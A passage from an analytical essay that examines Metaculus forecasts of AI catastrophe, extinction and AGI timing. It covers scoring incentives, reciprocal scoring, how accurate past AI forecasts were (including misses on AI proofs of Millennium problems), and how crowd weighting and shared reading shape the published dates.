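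Besiroglu's *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* gives different estimates, based on the Metaculus Prediction, a now-retired aggregate that favoured forecasters with good records. In September 2023, it put the chance of AI causing a catastrophe by 2100 at 6.16% and near-extinction at 3.39%. Both figures had roughly doubled since June 2022. AI accounted for over 90% of the near-extinction risk in the table. The post also gives a total of 1.9% for near-extinction from all causes, which must be left over from an earlier version because it is lower than the figure for AI alone.

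Far more people have answered a simpler question, jzima's *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* (2017). In October 2025, the median answer from about 1,800 forecasters was 1%. The Ragnarök answers are consistent with this estimate. Multiplying across each row of the table, adding the results and multiplying the sum by 33% gives a 4.4% chance of near-extinction. On another question, 44 forecasters gave a 22% chance that humanity would die out within 20 years of falling below 400 million people. Multiplying 4.4% by 22% gives about 1%.

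The match is partly luck, because more than a third of the total comes from "other risks", which had 30-odd forecasters, and the calculation leaves out two causes. lbiii (2024) asked whether AI would reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people before 2100, and 76 forecasters put the chance at 2%. This fits less well with the other forecasts, because it is slightly higher than the 1.8% for AI killing 95% of people, even though killing 95% is a much less extreme outcome.

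### Five years after AGI

In July 2024 Metaculus held a "focus week" on what the world would look like five years after AGI. The titles of the questions leave AGI undefined. In October 2026 Metaculus listed these answers:

| Five years after AGI | Median | Middle half | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans are extinct | 1% | – | 168 |
| Biological human population | 8.79 billion | 8.4–9.28 billion | 41 |
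| World economic growth per year | 7.41% | 3.38–11.6% | 35 |
| Share of the US population in work | 39.7% | 17.7–55.6% | 28 |
| World GDP per biological human | $25,700 | $19,000–36,200 | 18 |
| World GDP per biological or digital human | $23,800 | $17,900–33,700 | 17 |
| Someone has uploaded a human mind | 4.5% | – | 85 |

The median population forecast is about half a billion above today's population, roughly what ordinary growth would produce by the mid-2030s. That is consistent with the 1% forecast for extinction, but the median would be much the same if the chance were 20%, so the low end of the distribution is a better test of whether the two forecasts agree.

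In October 2024, Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, what will be the biological human population?* (2024) showed only a 3% probability of a population below five billion. In the same month, Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* showed a median of 1% but a mean of 13.2%. Metaculus averages forecasters' probability curves for quantities, so the 3% should be compared with the mean. If the same people had answered both questions consistently, the probability of a population below five billion would have been at least 13%.

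Only 28 forecasters answered one question and 70 answered the other, which may explain the gap. Metaculus had also announced the week's theme as the world after AGI "assuming that humans are not extinct". Forecasters may have applied that assumption to the population question. If so, the forecast of 8.79 billion covers only futures in which people survive and isn't evidence that they will.

The growth forecast is easily reconciled with human survival, but less easily with the site's other AI forecasts. Growth of 7.41% a year would be more than double the recent world rate and would enlarge the economy by 43% in five years. Forecasters expect superintelligence about 28 months after weak AGI, so five years after weak AGI it would have existed for more than two and a half years, while the world economy would still be growing more slowly than China's did in the 2000s. Forecasters could defend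 this by citing regulation or energy shortages. However, 35 people are too few to show what the site's users as a whole believe.

The two median forecasts of GDP per person differ by $1,900. If digital humans are mostly uploaded minds, and the chance of any uploading is 4.5%, the most likely number of digital humans is zero and the medians should be equal. They probably differ because 18 people answered one question and a partly different group of 17 answered the other.

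The 1% median for extinction also obscures disagreement, because a large minority of forecasters thinks extinction is a serious possibility. If half of the forecasts were at or below 1% and the mean was 13.2%, the other half must have averaged at least 25%. When 44 people had answered lbiii's question, the median was also 1%, but the mean was even higher, at 19.1%.

### Nobody collects points after extinction

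Some of the low probabilities given for human extinction may be a result of the scoring. The log score normally rewards honesty, because forecasters lose many points if they give a low probability to an event that then happens. But no forecaster would be alive to lose points after an extinction, so they have an incentive to give a lower probability than they believe.

Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of extinction is 10%. The last column below includes only points that someone would be alive to receive.

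| Forecast | Log score if people survive | Log score if they don't | Expected score | Expected score that anyone sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | −0.001 | −6.91 | −0.69 | −0.001 |
| 1% | −0.010 | −4.61 | −0.47 | −0.009 |
| 10% | −0.105 | −2.30 | −0.33 | −0.095 |
| 30% | −0.357 | −1.20 | −0.44 | −0.321 |

Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability of extinction they actually believe, provided that both extinction and survival are scored. If only survival counts, their best forecast is 0.1%, the lowest that Metaculus accepts, whatever they believe. Their expected score is then (1 − q) ln(1 − p), where q is the probability they believe and p is the one they submit, and it improves as p gets smaller.

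This problem is worse for the near-extinction questions. A conditional question normally goes unscored if its condition never comes true. Forecasters on the AI question can therefore earn points only if an AI catastrophe happens and the website still works afterwards, and in most such cases the catastrophe will have stopped short of near-extinction.

In a comment on Besiroglu's post, a user named Linch quoted a half-joking remark that the best strategy on extinction by 2100 was to enter the lowest possible probability. Linch thought some forecasters took this advice seriously, and warned readers not to defer to Metaculus on such questions.

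Another commenter replied that the reward was too remote to tempt anyone. They gave Metaculus a 6% chance of existing in 2100, a user a 1% chance of being alive then, and a living user a 15% chance of still caring about the points. The combined chance is about one in 10,000, so even a slight concern for accuracy should outweigh the points. This argument is good for 2100 but weaker for nearer deadlines, as the commenter admitted. will_aldred's question on extinction five years after AGI (2024) is scheduled to resolve on 1 January 2036, when most of its forecasters should still be alive to receive their scores if humanity survives.

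The forecasts suggest that the incentive to forecast low has a limited effect. Forecasters who cared only about points would not have put the chance of near-extinction after an AI catastrophe at 68%. The high means on the extinction questions also show that many people ignore the incentive. Nobody can tell how many of those who entered 1% believed it.

### Asking about smaller disasters

One remedy is to ask about events that people would survive and that might warn of something worse. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposes groups of short-range questions, each closely related to the long-range danger but not to the other questions. Forecasters would get scores within a few years, and the answers would show whether the world was moving toward the danger.

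Metaculus already has some questions of this kind. lbiii's question belongs to a set called "Conditional Trees: AI Risk", which also includes questions about nearer events. *Samotsvety probabilities for potential precursors of existential risk*, by the forecasting group Samotsvety (2024), cites a Metaculus forecast of 25% for an AI disaster that kills 1,000 people or does $200 billion of damage by 2032.

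Such a question could provide useful information about the risk of an AI catastrophe. Suppose that half of the futures leading to one would include a disaster of that size by 2032. Someone who starts with the 8% from the Ragnarök questions should then move to about 16% if the smaller disaster happens and to between 5% and 6% if it doesn't. These figures depend on the assumed share of one half, which no one can check.

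Smaller disasters are hard to forecast too. Six Samotsvety forecasters put the risk of a lesser AI catastrophe at 1%, 2%, 10%, 16%, 35% and 40%, which the group combined into an estimate of 9.7%.

Short-range questions might also help by identifying good forecasters, whose views on extinction would then deserve more weight. The best test so far is discouraging. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 experts and superforecasters, people with records of unusually accurate short-range forecasts, 172 questions about threats to humanity. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the institute compared their accuracy on the first 38 questions to resolve with their estimates of long-term risk. The correlations were all close to zero, so the most accurate forecasters weren't consistently more or less worried than the rest. Many of the 38 questions were about unlikely events that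 didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, so they may not have separated good forecasters from lucky ones very well.

### Predicting other people's forecasts

The other main remedy is reciprocal scoring, in which organisers split accurate forecasters into independent teams and reward each person for predicting the other team's median forecast. Organisers can pay the rewards within days instead of waiting for the outcome, so forecasters do not have to survive until 2100 to collect them.

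This works only if people expect the other team to try hard. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of three forecasters estimating how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They win a prize if their answers match. All three could lazily say zero, find 100 million in a quick search, or work out 500 million with a careful model, and none of them would gain by changing their answer alone. But if the others know that one of them always does the careful work, and expect careful work to lead to the same answer, their best strategy is to do it too.

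The method can also discourage forecasters from using private information. Someone who has read an obscure foreign article has reason to ignore it if the other team won't have seen it. One suggested remedy is to use large teams. If each of 50 opponents has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%. Friends on opposing teams could still agree on their answers in advance, so the organisers would need to keep the teams anonymous.

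In a June 2021 test of the method, 1,284 online volunteers forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, including Covid cases, temperatures and oil prices. One group could win $100 for accuracy and another for matching a panel of superforecasters. A control group had no reward for accuracy. On a standardised measure of error, where lower is better, the medians were −0.53 for the accuracy group, −0.52 for the matching group and −0.34 for the control group. The first two were statistically indistinguishable. On scores for whole distributions instead of single estimates, the matching group did slightly worse than the accuracy group, at −0.51 against −0.61.

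The experiment shows that people will work about as hard to predict good forecasters' answers as to predict real events, but it doesn't show that the method works for extinction. The volunteers and the superforecasters they were trying to match could all look up current oil prices and Covid cases. There is much less evidence about extinction to lead careful people to the same answer, and two teams can agree because they share a mistake.

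Reciprocal scoring could also hide the disagreement on Metaculus. A forecaster who believes the chance of extinction is 25%, but knows the median is usually 1%, should predict 1% for the other team. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend asking forecasters for both their own estimate and their prediction of the other team's. That would keep the 25% on record, although the quick reward would still depend only on the 1%.

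## How accurate the AI forecasts have been

By 2023, 152 of Metaculus's smaller AI questions had known answers, unlike its questions about extinction. They covered things like test scores, chip prices and numbers of research papers, and most were about events less than two years ahead. The crowd's forecasts were more accurate than guessing, by a small margin on yes-or-no questions and a larger one on quantities.

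### The tournament with the AI Index

Metaculus ran its first large AI tournament from December 2018 to December 2019 with the AI Index, a Stanford project that collects statistics about the field. The organisers used interviews to find 100 questions that might matter to policymakers, and forecasters made 2,700 predictions on them. *Measurement in AI Policy* (Mishra, Clark and Perrault, 2020) reports an average Brier score of 0.146 on the questions that had resolved.

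Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. A score of 0.146 is good. It is about what a forecaster would average by being 82% sure every time and right 82% of the time. But many of the 100 questions were still open, and the ones that resolve first may be the easiest. Metaculus was also slow to settle the rest. In 2021, someone who had written many of the questions on its AI subdomain, which had hosted the tournament, planned to resolve up to 40 overdue ones within weeks, but this still hadn't happened eighteen months later.

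### Were the forecasts "near chance"?

In March 2023 a critic on the effective altruism forum found that Metaculus's community prediction had a Brier score of 0.237 in the "artificial intelligence" category, compared with 0.126 for all questions on the site. The critic called the AI forecasts close to random.

Metaculus replied that this category contained only some of its AI questions. Its own analysis covered every resolved question in four AI categories. These included 64 binary questions, with 10,497 forecasts from 2,052 users, and 88 continuous questions, with 13,683 forecasts from 1,114 users.

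| | Binary questions (Brier score) | Continuous questions (CRPS) |
|---|---|---|
| Community prediction | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Metaculus Prediction | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| Always 50%, or a flat curve | 0.25 | 0.172 |

Whether 0.207 is a good Brier score depends on how hard the questions were. A forecaster who knows that an event has probability p, and forecasts p, gets an average score of p(1 − p). That is 0.09 for an event with a 10% chance and 0.25 for a coin toss. Someone who knows nothing and always answers 50% also scores 0.25. Even a forecaster who knows the true probabilities averages worse than 0.207 on events with a chance between about 30% and 70%.

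Metaculus also ran a simulation in which each of the 64 questions resolved yes with the probability that the crowd had given it. This made the crowd's forecasts perfectly calibrated by design, yet they scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. Metaculus concluded that nobody could rule out perfect calibration, and therefore that nobody could call the forecasts near chance. The second conclusion doesn't follow from the first, because perfectly calibrated forecasts can be no better than chance, as when a crowd gives a 50% probability of heads to each of 64 coin tosses.

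A better argument for Metaculus is that a crowd with opinions but no knowledge would score worse than 0.25. If it always said either 30% or 70% and the outcomes were coin tosses, half of its forecasts would score 0.09 and half would score 0.49, for an average of 0.29. Over 64 independent questions, luck would bring that average down to 0.207 less than once in a thousand tries. The questions weren't fully independent, since one burst of progress can settle several of them, but luck is still an unlikely explanation.

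Always saying 50% is also an easy benchmark to beat. About 36.5% of the binary questions in the critic's category resolved yes, and forecasting 36.5% for all of them would have scored 0.232, slightly better than the crowd's 0.237. But nobody could have known that figure in advance. A fairer benchmark is a rule based only on how earlier questions in the same categories resolved. It scored 0.248 on 56 AI questions, while the crowd scored about 0.21 on a slightly larger set. The crowd therefore knew a little more than the base rates showed.

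Three Metaculus employees wrote the reply, and a commenter asked for the data because of the obvious conflict of interest. One of the employees pointed to the site's public data interface and offered to send the code. There is little doubt about the arithmetic, because the critic got nearly the same number for the wider set of questions. The conflict of interest matters more for Metaculus's choices, such as which baseline to compare itself with.

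This is clearest for the continuous questions. The CRPS here is measured as a fraction of the question's range, from 0 to 1, so someone who names a single value and misses by a tenth of the range scores 0.1. The crowd's 0.096 beats the flat curve's 0.172 by far more than luck could explain. But a flat curve gives equal weight to every value the question writer allowed, including ones that no informed person would consider. If a test score stands at 88% and the question allows anything from 0% to 100%, a forecaster can easily beat the flat curve by assuming the score won't change much.

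The Metaculus Prediction did better than the community prediction on binary questions and slightly worse on continuous ones. One author explained that the crowd's worst forecast curves on AI were already too narrow, and extremising them made the error larger. Metaculus retired the Metaculus Prediction in 2024, so visitors to the site no longer benefit from its better accuracy on binary questions.

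### AI compared with other subjects

Metaculus suspected that AI questions are intrinsically harder than most, which is plausible. But the mix of yes and no outcomes was no less predictable for AI questions, since the base-rate rule did about equally badly on them (0.248) and on all questions (0.247). Forecasters on other subjects were much better at telling which questions would resolve yes, perhaps because they had better information, such as polls before an election.

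AI isn't the crowd's worst subject. In the critic's wider data, average Brier scores for most categories ran from about 0.04 to 0.30. Judged by the last forecast before the answer was known, the site's worst miss by early 2023 was on whether the cryptocurrency exchange FTX would default.

The score also depends heavily on when the forecasts are measured. In 2023, Metaculus's track-record page showed a score of 0.092 by default, because it used the crowd's forecast at the moment each question resolved. By then, news reports had often revealed the answer. Averaged over the whole time the questions were open, the score was about 0.126. The second number is more relevant to someone who has to act on a forecast today.

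### Too fast or too slow

For people who use the forecast dates for AGI, the direction of the errors matters more than their average size. If forecasters always expected AI to advance faster than it did, a reader could add a few years to their dates.

The earliest evidence weakly suggested that the Metaculus crowd expected AI developments too soon. By July 2021, 41 questions had resolved on whether some AI development would happen by a deadline, usually within a few months. A quarter of the way through each question's life, the crowd's probabilities added up to about 17 developments, but only 11 happened. If the questions had been independent and the crowd perfectly calibrated, so few would have happened only 2.5% of the time. But the questions weren't independent, and a result that low would have been quite ordinary under the crowd's more cautious 25th-percentile forecasts.

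The forecasts showed no such bias on sixteen questions about quantities. Progress was faster than forecast on eight and slower on eight. But the forecasts were overconfident. Only two answers fell inside the middle half of the crowd's distribution, compared with the eight expected from a well-calibrated crowd. Both were counts of the papers researchers would publish on a topic in a year, which are among the easiest things to forecast about AI.

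A larger study found errors in both directions. Open Philanthropy commissioned a tournament on AI progress in 2019, and by June 2023, 69 of its 111 questions had clear answers. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) found no statistically significant bias in either direction across those 69 questions, although about 40 of the answers were slower or lower than the median forecast. AI improved faster on benchmarks than the crowd expected, while computing power and the number of papers grew more slowly. Economic measures, such as technology companies' share prices, were also a little lower than expected, but that could have been chance.

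The crowd usually overestimated on the questions about papers, where 15 of the 17 answers were below its median. On the 32 benchmark questions, AI did better than the crowd's median forecast 20 times. Eight of the results were in the top tenth of the crowd's distribution, compared with about three expected if the crowd were well calibrated. Many of these questions were about the same benchmark on different dates, so they amount to fewer than 32 independent tests.

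| Question | Median forecast | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Best score at finding objects in photographs (COCO), January 2022 | 58.9 | 63.3 |
| Papers on reinforcement learning, February 2021 to February 2023 | 8,769 | 7,202 |
| Computing used for the largest AI training run by February 2023, in petaFLOPS-days | 57,278 | 31,713 |
| Graphics-card performance per dollar, January 2022 | 68.8 | 23.2 |
| Alphabet's market value, February 2023 | $1.84 trillion | $1.05 trillion |
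| Record score in Montezuma's Revenge, February 2023 | 1.48 million | 43,791 |

The benchmark errors were often small in practical terms. On another COCO question, for June 2021, the crowd put half of its probability between 57.3 and 57.6, in effect predicting that nobody would beat the existing record. About a month after the question closed, a new paper raised the record to 58.7. The forecast was wrong by little more than a point, but its predicted range was so narrow that it got one of the worst scores in the tournament. As weeks passed without a new record, forecasters seem to have become too sure that none was coming, even though records had been rising for years.

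The graphics-card forecast was wrong by a factor of three because shortages after the pandemic and demand from cryptocurrency miners drove up prices. The Montezuma's Revenge forecast failed because researchers stopped trying to raise the record. The question's range began at the existing record, so forecasters could hardly have guessed too low. To forecast a benchmark score, people must also predict whether researchers will try to improve it. A lack of interest in Montezuma's Revenge may also be holding up the weak AGI question.

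Prieto doubted that some of these measures have much to do with AI. The questions about the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, for example, mostly concern machines that simulate physics and the weather. Forecasts on those questions therefore don't show that the crowd overestimates how fast AI itself will progress.

The prize money doesn't seem to have produced careful forecasts. The average log score in this tournament was 0.70, where zero means no better than a flat curve, compared with 2.17 for continuous questions across the site. About 30% of the forecasts did worse than a flat curve. Top Metaculus forecasters and AI safety experts averaged 1.77 on the 11 resolved continuous questions in an earlier AI series, and their forecasts showed no sign of bias in either direction. They may have been better forecasters, or their questions may have been easier.

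Hobbhahn (2022) was more favourable in *How good were our AI timeline predictions so far?*, judging the crowd's accuracy and calibration decent on 22 questions with forecasts from December 2020 and January 2021. The questions covered the same four groups as the tournament and were probably tournament questions that resolved early, so the study adds little independent evidence. Forecasts of graphics-card prices and technology shares also had time to go wrong after the first questions resolved.

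All of these studies end before or soon after the release of GPT-4 in March 2023. Forecasts about more recent models have also been both too high and too low. Epoch AI, a research group, found that a panel asked about 2025 expected a top score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, but the best model reached 81%. The same panel underestimated progress on a test of hacking skill.

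### Mathematics

The crowd's biggest recent misses were in mathematics. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and until September 2026 only one had a solution.

A short-range forecast about these problems held up well. On clearthis and Caracoa's *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, 73 forecasters put the chance of a solution before July 2025 at 1%, and no AI system solved one by then. Forecasts with more distant dates did much worse. The table shows how they stood in November 2025, on the page of isinlor (2020), *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?*

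| Question | Forecast in November 2025 | Forecasters | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will AI solve the next Millennium problem? | 38% | 230 | OpenAI's AI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem |
| When will the next one be solved? | September 2031 (October 2028–February 2036) | 61 | September 2026 |
| When will the Riemann hypothesis be settled? | December 2059 | 21 | November 2026 |

The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, was the best-known open problem in mathematics. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on 20 November 2026 that he had proved it with the company's AI model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day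 with several checking programs.

Metaculus's forecasts moved in the right direction, but much too slowly. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that the forecast date for a proof was still in the 2040s in July 2026 and had moved up only to about 2035 just before the proof was announced. Mowshowitz adds that it is slightly unfair to treat these as live forecasts, because many users don't update their numbers. People who were paying attention probably expected a proof somewhat before 2035, but not nearly as early as 2026.

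If the July forecast had a median of 2045 and the chance of a proof was the same every year, the chance of one arriving by late November would have been between 1% and 2%. The crowd's actual forecast probably gave more weight to the early years, so the result may have been less surprising than that. This was still a bad miss, and it came only weeks after the Navier–Stokes solution, which the crowd had also expected years later than it came. The two misses aren't independent, because the same jump in AI's mathematical ability caused both.

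A fair assessment of the crowd should also include problems that remain unsolved. In November 2025 it estimated that P versus NP, another Millennium problem, would be solved in September 2072, and nobody has shown that date to be too late.

Some forecasts may be scored late because of how the questions' criteria are written. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) reports that OpenAI won't seek the prize for Navier–Stokes. About 10,000 agents worked on the problem for 88 hours, coordinated by several mathematicians who didn't contribute expert knowledge. A related Metaculus question requires an AI system to work independently and the proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal. People could dispute whether the agents worked independently, and OpenAI has less reason to hurry to publish in a journal if it doesn't want the prize. The crowd's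 date for that question was June 2035, which may turn out to be less wrong than its other dates for reasons unrelated to AI's mathematical ability.

The crowd's AGI forecasts have so far been too early, if they have been wrong at all. In 2023 its median date for weak AGI was January 2026, and that question was still open in October 2026. This is not a bad miss, since a median should be too early half the time, but moving the date earlier to correct for the crowd's late forecasts about mathematics would have made it worse. AI companies have good reason to work on famous mathematical problems but little reason to run the tests for weak AGI. No single correction, such as adding or subtracting five years, would have improved both kinds of forecast.

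### From months to years

The AGI questions are about a single event that has never happened before and is probably years away. People often defend the forecast dates by pointing to Metaculus's track record, which consists almost entirely of shorter-term questions about more familiar things.

There is a reasonable case that skill at short-range forecasting carries over to longer-range questions. Forecasters who have learned to use base rates, distrust exciting news and report the probabilities they actually believe don't lose those habits when the deadline is further away. In the AI tournament, Prieto found that forecasts made about two years ahead scored no worse than those made less than a year ahead. The AGI date also depends on things the crowd has forecast before, such as hardware, funding and regulation. Metaculus argues that knowing about these is necessary for a reliable forecast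 of AGI "in all but the very long term", though it might not be sufficient.

As of 2023, Metaculus's public record offered little evidence of how accurate forecasts are when made more than two years ahead. The scores are for the community prediction.

| Time before the question resolved | Brier score, all questions | Number | Brier score, AI questions | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At resolution | 0.092 | 1,710 | 0.198 | 46 |
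| 1 month | 0.112 | 1,463 | 0.205 | 40 |
| 6 months | 0.127 | 777 | 0.240 | 21 |
| 1 year | 0.145 | 334 | 0.254 | 13 |
| 3 years | 0.133 | 57 | 0.292 | 1 |
| 5 years | 0.278 | 8 | – | 0 |

Across all questions, accuracy falls surprisingly slowly up to three years out. The slow decline is partly an illusion, because each row contains different questions. Questions that stay open for years resolve yes less often, and rare events are easy to score well on. If only one long-range question in ten resolves yes, someone who answers 10% to all of them scores 0.09 without knowing anything else.

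At five years the crowd did worse than someone who always said 50%, but eight questions are too few to show that it was bad at forecasting. A calibrated forecaster who always said either 30% or 70% would average 0.21, and over eight questions luck alone would typically move that score by about 0.065 in either direction. The crowd's score of 0.278 is only about that far from the average, so a fairly good forecaster could easily have got it, or could have got a much better score, such as 0.15, by luck.

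On a small sample of 13 AI questions, the community prediction a year ahead was no more accurate than assigning 50% to each of them. The Metaculus Prediction scored 0.107 at the same distance, which is very good. Defenders of the site's long-range AI forecasts could cite that score, but the AGI dates people quote today come from the community prediction.

Questions that ask when something will happen are the closest in form to the AGI questions, but forecasts on them are especially hard to judge. By July 2021, seven of 41 such questions about AI had resolved, six of them earlier than the crowd's median date. This is only limited evidence that the crowd's dates were too late, because the sample excluded events that had yet to happen.

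A fairer test includes the questions that were still open. The crowd had given 11 of the 41 at least a 25% chance of resolving by that July, and its forecasts implied that at least six of the 11 would. Four did, or perhaps five, since commenters thought one more should have resolved. On this test, the crowd seems to have expected events slightly too early. Counting only resolved questions also distorts the record on the Millennium questions, where the two solved problems look like huge errors and the unsolved ones don't yet count.

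The crowd's errors make its forecasts of hardware and funding less useful. Its graphics-card forecast, made less than a year ahead, was off by a factor of three. If performance per dollar doubles every two and a half years, a factor of three equals about four years of progress. Prices later fell, so this error would have mattered less to a forecast for 2030 than to one for 2022. But an AGI forecast combines many such inputs, and no one knows whether their errors will cancel out.

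The lack of a precedent is a bigger problem than how many years away the event is. A forecaster predicting next year's count of papers can extend a trend. For the first AGI, forecasters have to decide which trend matters and how far along it AGI lies, and short-range questions don't test whether they can do that. Their frequent changes of mind are also a warning sign. Across 1,374 resolved questions, the crowd tended to score worse on those where its forecast moved the most. This is probably because hard questions lead people both to change their minds and to be wrong, not because updating makes forecasts worse. But the forecast date for general AI has moved by years at a time, so it looks more like the hard questions.

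The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is probably the best comparison so far. Like the arrival of general AI, it was a single event that many people had opinions about but for which nobody had a base rate. The crowd's date was off by about 33 years a year before the proof and by about nine years in the week before. However, only 21 people had contributed to the earlier forecast, compared with about 1,900 for general AI, and the larger crowd's forecast is less likely to depend on a few predictions that people have neglected to update.

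Metaculus's record gives some support to the early dates in the crowd's AGI forecast but almost none to the late ones. In October 2026, the crowd gave a 25% chance that general AI would arrive before late March 2028 and another 25% chance that it would arrive after October 2036. The second date was ten years away, and in 2023 Metaculus had only eight resolved questions with forecasts made even five years ahead.

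## Who makes the forecasts, and what rewards a forecast about the distant future

About 1,900 people have answered the general AI question. They selected themselves by finding the site, signing up and choosing to answer. Metaculus listed 1,499 forecasters on the question in February 2025, so roughly 400 joined over the next 22 months. Nobody seems to have published a survey of them, so their ages, jobs and countries are unknown, as is the number who work on AI.

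Aguirre has acknowledged that Metaculus users overlap with effective altruists. The site has also run prediction contests with Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, which is popular with rationalists. Rationalists are a mostly online community that tries to reason more clearly and has worried about AI for years. Alexander writes that both groups are easy to persuade to take forecasts seriously and are also the people most involved in AI safety. They are very likely heavily overrepresented among those who answer a question about AGI.

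This self-selection probably pulls the date earlier, because people who think AGI is a fantasy have little reason to forecast when it will arrive. But it also brings in people who know the subject. Alexander argued in July 2026, in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, that AI experts, including many rationalists and safety advocates, had predicted the course of AI better than superforecasters. The crowd's dates for mathematical breakthroughs were also too late, so adding a few years to correct for enthusiasm could be a mistake.

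### How many people the date depends on

The published date depends on far fewer than 1,900 people, because Metaculus gives recent forecasts much more weight. If all 1,900 forecasts were still active, the newest 100 would have 70% of the weight and the newest 200 would have 91%. Statisticians measure the effective size of a weighted sample by squaring the total weight and dividing by the sum of the squared weights. By that measure, the crowd's curve is about as noisy as a plain average of 170 forecasts.

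The weighting limits the effect of old forecasts. Suppose nobody who answered before February 2025 ever updated their forecast, and the 400 newcomers arrived at a steady rate and never updated theirs either. Half of the weight would still go to forecasts less than about three months old, and 91% to forecasts less than eleven months old. Some people do update, so the typical forecast is probably newer than that. But a delay of a few months still matters when opinion is changing quickly.

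Old forecasts are a worse problem on questions that few people answer. When 21 people had answered the question about the Riemann hypothesis, the newest five forecasts had about half the weight, and all five could have been years old. The site automatically withdraws old forecasts, but this hardly helps on questions that run for decades, because the withdrawal takes years to apply.

### Errors that averaging cannot remove

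As with Aguirre's laboratory measurements, averaging reduces the forecasters' independent errors but not the ones they share, such as a common misjudgement of how much a robot can learn from text. Most real crowds make both kinds. If the forecasters have typical error s, and a fraction r of the squared error is common to all of them, then:

typical error of the average of N forecasts = s × √(r + (1 − r)/N)

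The table uses a typical error of ten years and compares independent forecasters with ones who share 30% of their squared error.

| Number of forecasters | Error if independent | Error if 30% is shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 years | 10 years |
| 10 | 3.2 years | 6.1 years |
| 170 | 0.8 years | 5.5 years |
| 1,900 | 0.2 years | 5.5 years |

If forecasters share 30% of their error variance, going from one forecaster to ten reduces the error by almost four years, and adding another 1,890 reduces it by about seven months more. Even a much larger crowd would be no more accurate than three or four independent forecasters.

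Nobody knows the right value of r for AGI. We can't estimate it from the crowd's curve, because an error that everybody makes shifts all the forecasts together and leaves the spread unchanged. Detecting a shared error requires comparing many past forecasts with what happened, and the crowd has no such record for AGI.

### Sources that read one another

Forecasters can make the same errors because they have similar backgrounds or read the same things. Metaculus encourages shared reading by letting users attach "key factors" to a question. The general question's page displayed one such key factor, the November 2026 post about an intelligence explosion in 2027. The post came from the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes forecasts and scenarios about AI. Visitors could therefore see another forecaster's date before entering their own. It is unknown how many people changed their forecasts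 because of it.

Forecasters can reasonably learn from one another, but readers go wrong when they count the resulting forecasts as separate evidence. If a research group, a crowd and a podcaster studied AGI separately and predicted it would arrive in 2028, 2034 and 2040, the average would be 2034, and the 12-year gap would correctly suggest that nobody knows very much.

Now suppose the crowd reads the research group's report before answering and moves halfway towards it, to 2031. The podcaster reads both forecasts and moves halfway towards their average, to late 2034. The three dates now lie within seven years and average early 2031. The dates look more certain and closer to the present, though nobody has learned anything new about AI. The research group's evidence accounts for 62.5% of the new average, up from a third.

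The real network has more links than this, because 80,000 Hours and RAND both cite Metaculus when they discuss how expectations have changed, and their readers can then forecast on Metaculus. The agreement that impressed Sarma and colleagues is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if the forecasters never read one another's work. One Metaculus user seems to have had a similar worry, because the list of key factors also includes "The Act of forecasting changes the forecast itself", labelled as increasing uncertainty.

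### Copying the crowd

A forecaster can also copy the published community prediction instead of researching the question. Metaculus reports that this prediction averages a peer score of 14.8 and has ranked in the top ten of the site's overall leaderboard in every two-year period since 2016. Someone who managed to copy it at all times would therefore rank among the best forecasters on the site without making any estimates of their own.

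Temporarily hiding the crowd's number makes this harder, but annoys visitors who came to see it. A reader of Astral Codex Ten complained about finding an interesting question and having to come back in three weeks for the answer.

Copied forecasts can do harm even when they match the existing date, because new forecasts get a lot of weight and reduce the weight of older ones that somebody thought about. Suppose the newest 100 forecasters hold 70% of the weight, and some news justifies moving the date four years earlier. If they all respond to the news, the published date moves by about 2.8 years (treating the median as if it were an average). If 60 of them copy the old date instead, it moves by only about 1.1 years, and an outsider may think the crowd considered the news and found it unimpressive.

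### What a good date would earn

The scoring rule gives people very little reason to do better than this on a question that stays open for decades. The general question opened in August 2020 and was due to close in December 2199, but Metaculus later moved the closing date to 2080. If general AI arrives in April 2030, the crowd's median forecast, the question will have been open for less than ten years, and the remaining decades will count as zeros in everyone's average score. Metaculus states this rule for questions in general and makes no exception for questions about dates, although its worked example is a yes-or-no question.

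If excellent research made a forecaster's curve three times as high at the right date as it would otherwise have been, the forecaster would gain 100 × ln(3)/2, or about 55 points, over a full scoring period. The table shows how much of that gain they would keep.

| Forecasting since | Share of period, 2199 close | Points gained | Share of period, 2080 close | Points gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
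| August 2020 | 5% | 3 | 16% | 9 |
| December 2026 | 2% | 1 | 6% | 3 |

On a yes-or-no question that closes on schedule after a month, someone who was going to say 60% but learns that the true chance is 80% gains 13 points on average by saying 80% instead. That is more than the best figure in the table, and they get it within weeks. Prizes also favour short questions. The Metaculus Cup for autumn 2026 distributes its $5,000 after a season of about four months.

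Even with the zeros, forecasters get the best expected score by submitting the probability curve they believe, but the zeros make the reward for hard work tiny. A sensible forecaster who wanted points would enter a rough date for AGI, or copy the crowd's, and spend the time on a question that resolves sooner, such as next month's petrol prices.

### Why people answer anyway

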